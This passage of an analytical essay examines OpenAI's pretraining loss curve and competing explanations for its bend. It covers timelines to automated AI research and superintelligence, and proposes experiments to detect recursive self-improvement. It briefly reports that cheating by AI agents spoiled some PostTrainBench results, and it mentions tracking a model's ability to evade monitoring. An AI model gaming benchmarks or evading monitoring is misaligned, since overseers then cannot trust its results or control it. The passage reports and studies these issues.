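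A scaling law converts loss into effective compute. The simplest version is the curve from Microsoft AI's scaling ladder with $E$, the loss that no amount of compute can remove, set to zero. Reducing the loss from $L_1$ to $L_2$ then multiplies effective compute by

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

OpenAI has not published its exponent. Assume that $\alpha$ is 0.05 and that the loss stood at 0.90 in February 2026. A fall of 0.022 in a year then takes 1.6 times the effective compute, while a fall of 0.156 takes 45 times. The answer is very sensitive to the exponent:

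| Assumed α | Yearly growth in effective compute at the old slope | Yearly growth at the new slope | Yearly fall in loss if effective compute grows 11-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.3 times | 570 times | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 times | 45 times | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 1.3 times | 7 times | 0.19 |

The last column is a rough guide to a normal pace. Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI are a tripling of software efficiency and a nearly fourfold rise in compute each year, which multiply to about 11-fold. At that rate, the fall of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fits an exponent between 0.03 and 0.05, so the last row is probably too generous.

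Whichever exponent is right, the old slope of 0.022 is far below the normal pace, so OpenAI's base models were improving much more slowly than its growing resources should have allowed. The new slope is about 1.5 to 2.5 times the normal pace in the first two rows, which is much less than a sevenfold acceleration.

The new slope will be hard to sustain, because steady growth in effective compute lowers the loss by a fixed percentage each year, which is a smaller absolute drop each time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, lowering the loss by 0.156 a year would take about a 45-fold increase in effective compute in the first year and a 110-fold increase in the second. If some of the loss is irreducible ($E > 0$), both figures are higher.

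### Four explanations

Each of the main explanations for the bend implies something different about OpenAI's next models:

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| AI now does much of the pretraining research | Loss keeps falling at least as fast, even if training compute grows no faster than before |
| OpenAI used much more training compute | The fall slows when compute stops growing so quickly, and a graph of loss against compute has no bend |
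| OpenAI repaired a stalled programme | The fall slows to a normal pace once the company has used up its saved ideas and spare processors |
| The measurement is misleading | The bend shrinks on other test texts, or with a correction for how each model divides text into tokens |

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes the case for a repair. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, very close to the bend. By gw's account, it is common knowledge in the field that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before that. The company would have solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then trained a few larger models on processors that it could not use well before.

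gw also checks the timing. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, and gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves room for a second large run. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The scaling law can be used to test whether two years of saved-up research would be enough to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76. With $\alpha = 0.05$, that drop takes about 29 times the effective compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of algorithmic progress, all equivalent to a gain of roughly 3 to 4 times a year. Two years of such gains multiply effective compute by 9 to 16, so a training run only two to three times as large would cover the rest. With $\alpha = 0.03$, the run would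 have to be 18 to 31 times as large. A company whose compute grew nearly fourfold a year could have 14 times as much after two years, somewhat short of the low end of that range.

This calculation overstates the effect of the new algorithms, because OpenAI must have used some of them in its earlier models. It still shows that ordinary research and growth could account for most of the fall without much help from agents.

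The timing also makes agents an unlikely cause of the bend. If a training run takes three to four months, OpenAI had settled the design of its February and March models by late 2025. dprkay guesses that pretraining advances take three to six months longer than post-training advances to show up in models. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI worked fewer hours than people did. Coding assistants were already helping researchers in 2025, so AI probably contributed something, but it should have contributed more to the later models than to the ones at the bend.

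More training compute is part of the repair explanation, but it could also explain the fall in loss by itself. OpenAI had already achieved a lower loss by training a larger model, GPT-4.5. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show directly how much of the fall came from larger runs, but OpenAI has not published one.

### Whether the bend is real

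Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has about twice as many tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch.

A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text in fewer tokens, so the average token is harder to predict. If o200k needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old scale. Some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would then be due to the change of tokenizer, and the ratio between the two slopes would drop from about 7 to between 4 and 5. The switch happened in 2024, so a tokenizer change could explain the fall since February 2026 only if there was another one.

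OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. A small test set doesn't make the comparison between models very noisy, because they all predict the same tokens. The greater risk is that the sample is unrepresentative. Ord points out that developers now put more emphasis on code in training, which would lower the loss on a code test without making the model better at everything else. OpenAI's agents have also been writing more of its software, and if the test contains their code, models trained on similar code would predict it more easily.

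In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on three datasets each of web text, code and miscellaneous text, correcting for differences between tokenizers. The three kinds of text gave very similar results, which suggests that measuring loss on code is not a serious problem. But individual datasets agreed less well with one another, and OpenAI's test uses code from a single company. Testing the same 13 models on a few public datasets would be a cheap way to settle the question.

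### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss record is a partial check on the repair explanation, because nobody has reported a similar stall there. According to Techkoll, METR updated its November post to say that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

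Anthropic also measured loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company is not comparable with 0.80 at the other. Only the slopes are worth comparing, and only roughly, because the same improvement can lower the loss by different amounts on different texts.

The comparison suggests that a repair is the main reason for OpenAI's sharp bend, because Anthropic, which had no known stall, has a milder one. But a repair doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, which could come from AI help with research or from a single unusually large run, such as the one for Mythos.

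### Loss and capability do not move together

Neither METR's capability index, MCI, nor Epoch AI's, ECI, shows a break in its trend in early 2026, when the trend in OpenAI's loss changed. If loss is a good measure of intelligence, their trends should have changed at the same time.

The opposite happened in 2024, when progress on ECI sped up but OpenAI's loss stayed flat. Epoch AI dates the speedup to April and reports a smaller one, of 40%, that October in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o have nearly the same loss but are 18 points apart on ECI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning.

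GPT-4.5 and o3 came out two months apart. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss, but o3 scores almost ten points higher. Similarly, oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index. That is a gain of ten points in eight months, or about 15 points a year, which was Anthropic's normal pace before the acceleration that METR measured.

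On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in their base loss and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem or correct a mistake. Using tokens better can raise benchmark scores even if the loss barely changes. Both indices let models use a flexible number of output tokens, so they reflect a combination of the two factors. The balance between these factors has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

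On this view, reinforcement learning supplied most of OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining supplied a larger share in 2026. The index could keep rising in a straight line through this change, but it would be a coincidence if gains from reinforcement learning shrank at just the rate that gains from pretraining grew.

Alternatively, the index itself may tend to produce straight lines. dprkay notes that people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and developers train models in response to benchmarks. A scale built from such tests might hide a real change in the pace of progress. Loss doesn't have this weakness, because the test text stays the same, but its units don't correspond to any particular ability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

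OpenAI has a sharp bend in loss but no matching bend in capability, while Anthropic has only a mild bend in loss but a clear one in capability, which nostalgebraist says is visible even on the public index. OpenAI therefore appears to have accelerated most if judged by loss alone, and Anthropic if judged by the capability indices alone.

### Loss as the basis for a limit

Pachocki published the record to propose that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to train past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

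A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that much of the speedup in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A company could therefore stay within a limit on training compute and still train better and better models. A better base model would normally have a lower loss, so measuring loss could reveal progress that a compute limit would not prevent.

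Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, however, Kaplan sees three drawbacks:

- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as the three Sonnet models show.
- Developers can change the number through the way they train the model or format the test. Ivanov gives an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss but could be as capable as any other.
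- A limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pretraining.

Ivanov's study estimates how much progress a limit would leave untouched. The 19 open-weight models are all reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's capability from its base loss and its release date:

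$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,L + c\,t$$

Here $t$ is the release date in years, and $c$ is the yearly gain among models with the same loss. The estimate of $c$ is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would continue under a fixed limit on loss, and the limit would cut the pace roughly in half at most.

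Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. OpenAI's record suggests that the remaining progress could be faster for them. Its models gained about 9.5 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with little change in loss. Some of that gain came from the introduction of reasoning models, which can happen only once, but a company that could no longer lower its loss would also put more people and processors into other improvements.

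A limit might also only delay progress in pretraining. Lorica notes that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. Those improvements could then arrive together, as happened at OpenAI if gw is right about the two stalled years.

Kaplan instead proposes tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others. The measure of research speedup bears most directly on recursive acceleration, but it is also the hardest to obtain, as METR's wide range of estimates shows.

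### From a curve to a cause

An outsider can use a series of losses to date a change and trace it to pretraining. To separate better software from larger runs, they also need to know how much compute each model used. Suppose OpenAI disclosed that its model with a loss of 0.76 used ten times as much training compute as a model with a loss of 0.90. With $\alpha = 0.05$, that fall in loss is equivalent to a 29-fold increase in compute, so better software would account for the remaining factor of about 3.

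That factor would still include gains from both people's and agents' ideas. A better optimizer lowers the loss by the same amount whoever thought of it, so identifying the cause requires other records, such as who proposed a change and how long the work would have taken without AI.

The next few models could still narrow the possible explanations for the fall in loss. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. At the new slope, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the middle of that range in about five months. It would take 10 to 16 months at the normal pace for exponents of 0.05 and 0.03, and more than three years at the slope of the stalled years. OpenAI's unreleased model already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the fall had not ended by November. If the loss keeps falling at this rate well into 2027, two years of saved-up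 research will no longer be enough to explain it, but a much larger training run still could explain it.

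## Forecasts built on this evidence

To turn today's speedup into a date, a forecaster has to decide how much AI helps now, how quickly that help is growing and how much help a milestone requires. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a simple version of this calculation in August 2026. It subtracts 1 from the coding uplift, which leaves the part that AI adds, and assumes that this part keeps doubling at a constant rate. The wait until the milestone is then

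$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{u^{*}-1}{u_0-1}$$

where $u_0$ is the uplift today, $u^{*}$ is the uplift at the milestone and $d$ is the doubling time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expects the fastest progress, put today's uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The part that AI adds then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Other values give other dates:

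| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| The milestone requires an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Today's uplift is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| The doubling time is 10 months | 42 months | Early 2030 |

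The forecast depends mostly on the doubling time, and there is little evidence for it. Anthropic's staff reported a coding uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and about 4 seven months later, which implies a doubling time of around two months. But the first figure came from some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second from a wider group. The forecasters lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months because the second survey was about Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

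### Milestones before dates

That calculation gives a date for the Automated Coder, the first milestone in the table below. The last milestone comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

| Milestone | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
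| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as the survey defines it | A commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as a person |

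A company could reach either of the first two milestones in private, with a system that excels at AI research but does legal work badly. The survey's AGI has to be on sale at a limited price and good at every kind of office work. The survey question is also about when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be a while after it first does. Someone can therefore expect SAR in 2027 and AGI decades later without contradiction.

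TED-AI sets a higher standard of skill than the survey's AGI. Anyone who expects TED-AI before 2028 should therefore expect the survey's AGI at about the same time, unless high running costs or a delayed release hold the survey's AGI back.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, he gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the other forecasters expected it later.

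On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought SAR would likely arrive in 2027. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The implied speedup was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

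The November update uses several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speedup gained with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
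| Run the full model and keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The first three methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so a 2027 date for SAR requires only that recent trends continue, not that recursive acceleration strengthens. Recursive acceleration matters more for the next step, TED-AI, which could arrive before 2028 only if AI researchers get there from SAR within months.

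The first method depends heavily on how good AI's taste already is. In August the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's own test of earlier models gave less favorable results. Neither test covers a frontier company's most expensive decisions, such as which large run to start.

The third method has a different weakness: the tasks that Claude already leads were presumably the easiest to hand over, so the rest may take longer. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

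Lifland and colleagues got the earliest date, February 2027, by simulating many possible futures with the full model and discarding those that didn't match the 1.7-fold speedup. The remaining futures had very low probability in the model, and in them AI typically already has the taste of a median researcher. If METR's estimate is too high, or the model is wrong in some other way, this method keeps the wrong futures. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 gives later dates, because growth is slower in the futures that meet both requirements. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

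Agreement between the methods is only mildly reassuring, because they share much of their data and because three other methods had also agreed in August, shortly before METR's figure departed from the model's forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and points out that when growth is exponential, a small change in the acceleration can shift the date a lot.

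### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra uses a simpler argument to reach a stronger conclusion. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect uplift to grow by default.

The forecast depends almost entirely on whether the speedup compounds. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace. If it stays there, the next twelve months bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles every six months, they bring 4.3 years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, 10.8. Even starting from 1.3 times the old pace, near the bottom of METR's range, doubling every three months brings 7 years' worth. So an error in METR's estimate matters less here than an error about compounding, and METR's record is too short to rule out the second kind.

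The extrapolation is also "naive" in that it assumes no new obstacle will appear, such as a shortage of processors for experiments or a kind of research that AI does badly. METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next year, but Cotra had not seen the withheld analysis behind that judgement.

### Davidson's two questions

Davidson treats how soon AI will fully automate AI research and whether progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute as separate questions. This is because a company could automate all its research and still improve its models at a steady rate.

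On the first question, Davidson made a strong update towards earlier dates. AI already speeds up research more than Davidson had expected, and its contribution is growing faster. On the second, the update towards an explosion was only moderate. It comes from splitting the loop into three stages:

- Higher capability brings more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than before, because labour rose a great deal while the capabilities index rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.
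- More labour brings more total research effort. This stage looks only slightly stronger, because experiment compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace.
- More effort brings higher capability. This stage looks a bit stronger, since some of the speedup in late 2025 probably came from progress having become easier.

The second stage is the weak point, and Davidson grew more cautious about it within a week. The first version of the article, from 12 November, said the evidence ruled out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. The 18 November version says only that the evidence counts against the most extreme view.

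Lifland and colleagues also list a toy model of Davidson's among their methods. It gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress alone can sustain an explosion, which Davidson regards as unsettled. Davidson is less confident of an explosion than they seem to be. The first version of the article forecast that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

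### Slower forecasts

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

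The institute polled the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before METR's assessment, Anthropic's 26% figure and the loss records. One of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already looks too slow. The experts' median forecast was that the length of software task AI can complete with 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the poll was still open.

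Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The panel's dates for AGI are therefore probably too late as well, though a record on software and benchmarks is weak evidence of how long AI will take to master every other office job.

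Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, makes a more direct challenge in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. One objection is that the step from SAR to TED-AI may be hard. AI that excels at AI research might still need data from law, medicine or management, which people can collect only slowly, and it may be difficult to train AI on work that is hard to score. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives no reason to think this step is easy.

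Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic greatly increased the compute it uses for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more processors when they become more productive. A model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicts that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, with no change in how much AI helps.

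The last main objection is that the reported labour uplift can't be right. In Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold speedup of each researcher implies that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. Asked a similar question, the median OpenAI researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times per researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress, but expects the true figures to be somewhat higher.

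Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4, which matches METR's estimate with every developer's models included but is well below the 1.9 in its main analysis, so much remains unexplained. The OpenAI question also understates the total uplift, because GPT-5.2 already helped a lot with coding. The argument about experiment compute is stronger, and it bears on whether AI can advance the frontier by itself. If better AI helps only when a company also buys more processors for experiments, progress still depends on extra compute.

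Tadepalli's remaining evidence is that Google DeepMind has nearly caught up in public models, although its internal models were apparently weaker. If help from AI determined which companies led, those with the best internal models should have widened their lead. But companies that are behind have other advantages, so this is weak evidence about how fast the frontier advances.

Some of the disagreement is smaller than the dates suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Despite his later median, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, compared with Kokotajlo's estimate of over 50%.

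### What the next year could show

The fast forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown would make most of these tests uninformative. Without a slowdown, the update by Lifland and colleagues will look wrong if frontier companies still need human researchers at the end of 2027 to decide what to try. An earlier sign that it is wrong would be the share of AI-led work at Anthropic leveling off well below 100%.

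Cotra's extrapolation could fail sooner. If progress in mid-2027 is still at about twice its old pace, the acceleration has not compounded, and the forecast of superintelligence within a year also fails.

A stall in automation would count against Davidson's first update. The second is harder to test before AI does all the research, but if the labour uplift kept growing and the pace of progress did not increase further, that would point to the compute bottleneck Davidson still considers plausible.

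The panel's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and its superforecasters expected this by 2028. One year is enough to test these nearer forecasts, but not to refute a median of 2050. If AI reaches that success rate in early 2027 and also outperforms professionals in many fields outside software, the later dates would be hard to defend.

Tadepalli's doubts would weaken if a controlled study found that researchers work several times as fast with AI, or if Anthropic kept up its pace while its experiment compute grew no faster than usual. Erdil predicts that within the next year AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI did neither, that would suggest that even Erdil expects too much. If an AI company no longer needed its human researchers, that would be strong evidence against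 a median of 2040.

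## Evidence that would separate automation from recursive acceleration

Most forecasts take a year or more to fail. AI companies could find out sooner, by experiment, whether their tools only save work or also speed up the making of better tools. Six tests would help, each covering a different part of the chain:

| Test | Result that favours ordinary automation | Result that favours recursive acceleration |
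|---|---|---|
| Withhold the tool from some projects at random | The tool raises output by about the same amount with each new model | The gain in output grows with each new model |
| Hold training and experiment compute fixed | Software gains shrink from round to round | Software gains grow from round to round |
| Repeat small-scale gains at 10 and 100 times the scale | The gains fade, or last but come no faster | Newer models find lasting gains faster than older ones did |
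| Record every human decision and repair | Progress depends on people as much as before | Newer models need less help, and the pace still rises |
| Have successive models train the same base model on the same budget | They all train it about equally well | Each trains it better than the one before |
| Check whether faster growth outlasts the one-off gains | Growth falls back to its old rate | Growth keeps rising, although people and processors increase no faster than before |

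### Withholding the tool at random

A company could randomly assign half of its research projects to use agents for three months and the other half to work without them. Reviewers who don't know which projects used agents would then count the results worth keeping. Without random assignment, researchers would give agents the tasks agents do best, making agents look more useful than they are.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two such trials that METR has run with software developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

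That slowdown is now history, because it came from the tools of early 2025. The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The estimates that METR (2026) published are:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
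| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take a person twenty. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken.

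*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* examines how much the trial's missing tasks and developers could affect its result. The overall speedup was about 6%, but it ranged from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Adjusting for what was missing, with assumptions chosen to favour AI, gives a speedup of about 20%.

In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* avoided the problem by having all participants work on the same task with AI and varying only the model. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

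Nobody had to work without AI, so nobody had that reason to refuse to take part. The trial can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, but it does show that the help increased from one model to the next, which recursive acceleration requires. It was a pilot with a single task, speeding up code, which is one of the things Claude does best. It also counted only the time people spent working, so the saving in calendar time would be smaller if Fable 5 worked longer on its own between instructions.

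Surveys are cheaper than trials but harder to trust. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the extra value were only 1.4 to 2 times. The estimates differ partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an elaborate dashboard for a small project.

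The respondents estimated their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown at the time. The respondents and the trial participants were different people doing different tasks, so both results could be right. But METR was able to check the public work of two of the seven respondents who claimed the largest gains, and it was confident that both had overstated them.

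Anthropic reported that its engineers added 8 times as much code per day. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate how much coding agents increased researchers' output. If each line is as useful as before, every economic model Kwa tried implies that the agents alone more than doubled it. That assumption is the weak point, and others at METR disagree with the analysis.

Even a well-run trial of AI agents can overstate what a company would gain by giving them to everyone. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but not all of the gain reached finished software. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. If a trial gives agents to only half of a company's projects, reviewers may keep up, with a backlog forming only when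 every project has them.

The comparison would also be biased toward understating the benefit of agents, because projects without them still use libraries, datasets and repaired infrastructure that agents helped produce.

### Holding compute fixed

The next test checks whether agents improve the software or just use more processors. Two teams, one with agents and one without, get the same processors for the same period. Each then trains a final model with the same amount of compute. For the comparison to be fair, the compute used to run the agents has to come out of their team's budget.

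If the team with agents trains the better model, the agents have produced progress without extra compute. Such a result inside Anthropic would weaken Tadepalli's suspicion that much of the company's speedup comes from more experiment compute. One round can't show whether each advance speeds up the next, so to test that, the company would have to repeat the comparison several times with the latest models and the same number of processors.

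If gains shrink from round to round, the feedback loop would be below the growth model's threshold. Progress could not keep accelerating on fixed compute, though a weaker feedback loop could still exist.

The equal budgets can also leave out compute that was used elsewhere. If one team trains on answers from a stronger model, it benefits from the compute that went into that model. Both teams should get the same outside data, and the rules should forbid distillation or at least count it toward the budget.

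A test with a fixed computing budget may also understate what agents can do if the best algorithms help only in large runs. A frontier company is unlikely to keep its total computing power fixed for a year, but it could do so for two small teams.

### Repeating the gain at a larger scale

Suppose an agent finds a change that gives a compute multiplier of 1.3 on a small model. The company would train models with and without the change at 10 and 100 times the original compute, and recalculate the multiplier at each size. If the multiplier falls to 1.2 and then 1.1, the trend suggests no gain at 1,000 times the original compute.

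The first comparison should repeat the test at its original size, because the best of many attempts is partly lucky. If an agent tries 300 useless ideas and chance typically moves each score by 1%, the best will look nearly 3% better than the baseline. If that apparent gain disappears in a later test, a change in scale did not cause the loss.

The company also has to tune the old and new recipes equally at every model size. If the old recipe's settings were chosen for small models, it may do badly at 100 times the scale, and the new recipe would then seem to keep its advantage. The test also only covers ideas that looked good in a small model.

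Running one pair at each of the two larger sizes takes as much compute as 220 of the original runs, which is feasible for the smallest experiments. At 100 times the scale, one of Karpathy's five-minute runs would take a little over eight hours on the same processor. Pretraining MAI-Thinking-1 took several hundred thousand times more processor time than that eight-hour run, so passing the test at 100 times the scale would still leave most of the gap to the frontier untested.

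A lasting gain may still come from ordinary automation. To test for recursion, the company would have to check whether each generation of models finds more or larger lasting gains than the previous one on the same research budget.

### Recording human decisions and repairs

A log of a training cycle would list each decision, who proposed it, who approved or changed it, and what happened next. It would include repairs and choices that are easy to forget, such as the goal, the budget and when to stop. The log would show how much a company's progress depends on human direction, which none of the tests so far can measure.

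Counting log entries isn't enough, because decisions differ so much in importance. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, one human instruction to change strategy raised a final score by up to 17 points. A log of that run might show an agent making hundreds of choices and a person making one. A log can also overstate human involvement, because approving every change without reading it can look like careful supervision.

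A company could measure the value of human decisions by picking at random whose choice to follow when a researcher wants to overrule an agent, at least in experiments where a bad one would waste little. If the agents' choices do as well as the researchers', people have become less necessary for that kind of decision. Anthropic's test of research judgement came close to this, but a second Claude judged the suggestions and nobody carried them out.

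A log with hardly any human entries would be evidence of automation only. Recursive acceleration would also require the models to improve faster without a matching increase in compute.

### The successor test

The most direct test of the third link is to give successive models the same base model to train, with the same data, software, time and computing budget. If the newer models consistently produce better-trained models, they have become better trainers.

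Some existing tests come close to providing this evidence. Anthropic gives each new Claude the same code to speed up, and PostTrainBench gives every agent the same four small models to train. METR (2026) included a limited-budget version of the nanoGPT contest in its September pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. In tests like these, newer models have usually been better trainers than older ones.

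A newer model may be a better trainer because people had more processors or better ideas when they made it. To show that help from an older AI tool caused the improvement, a company would need to make two versions of the new model, one with the tool and one without, using equal compute and equally skilled staff. It would then give both versions the same training job. Recursive acceleration requires the version made with the tool to be the better trainer, by enough to matter when the next model is made.

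This comparison is expensive because it requires large models, since small ones make poor research agents. A cheaper option is to start both versions from the same pretrained model and vary only the post-training. For example, Cursor could train one version of Composer on practice environments that an earlier Composer prepared and another on environments that people prepared, then have each version prepare the next set.

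Old tasks also become less useful for measuring research skill. The winning nanoGPT recipes may be in a new model's pretraining data, so the model could repeat them without doing any research. A training program may also have little waste left to remove, which would make a much better trainer look only slightly better. The organisers therefore need secret tasks with plenty of room for improvement. They also need checks for the kind of cheating that spoiled some PostTrainBench results.

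### An invented example

A tool can do well on the first two tests and fail this one. The company, tool and numbers in this example are invented.

A company randomly assigns an agent called Tuner to 20 of 40 similar research projects. In three months, those 20 projects produce 30 useful improvements, and the other 20 produce 15. Tuner doubles output, so it passes the first test.

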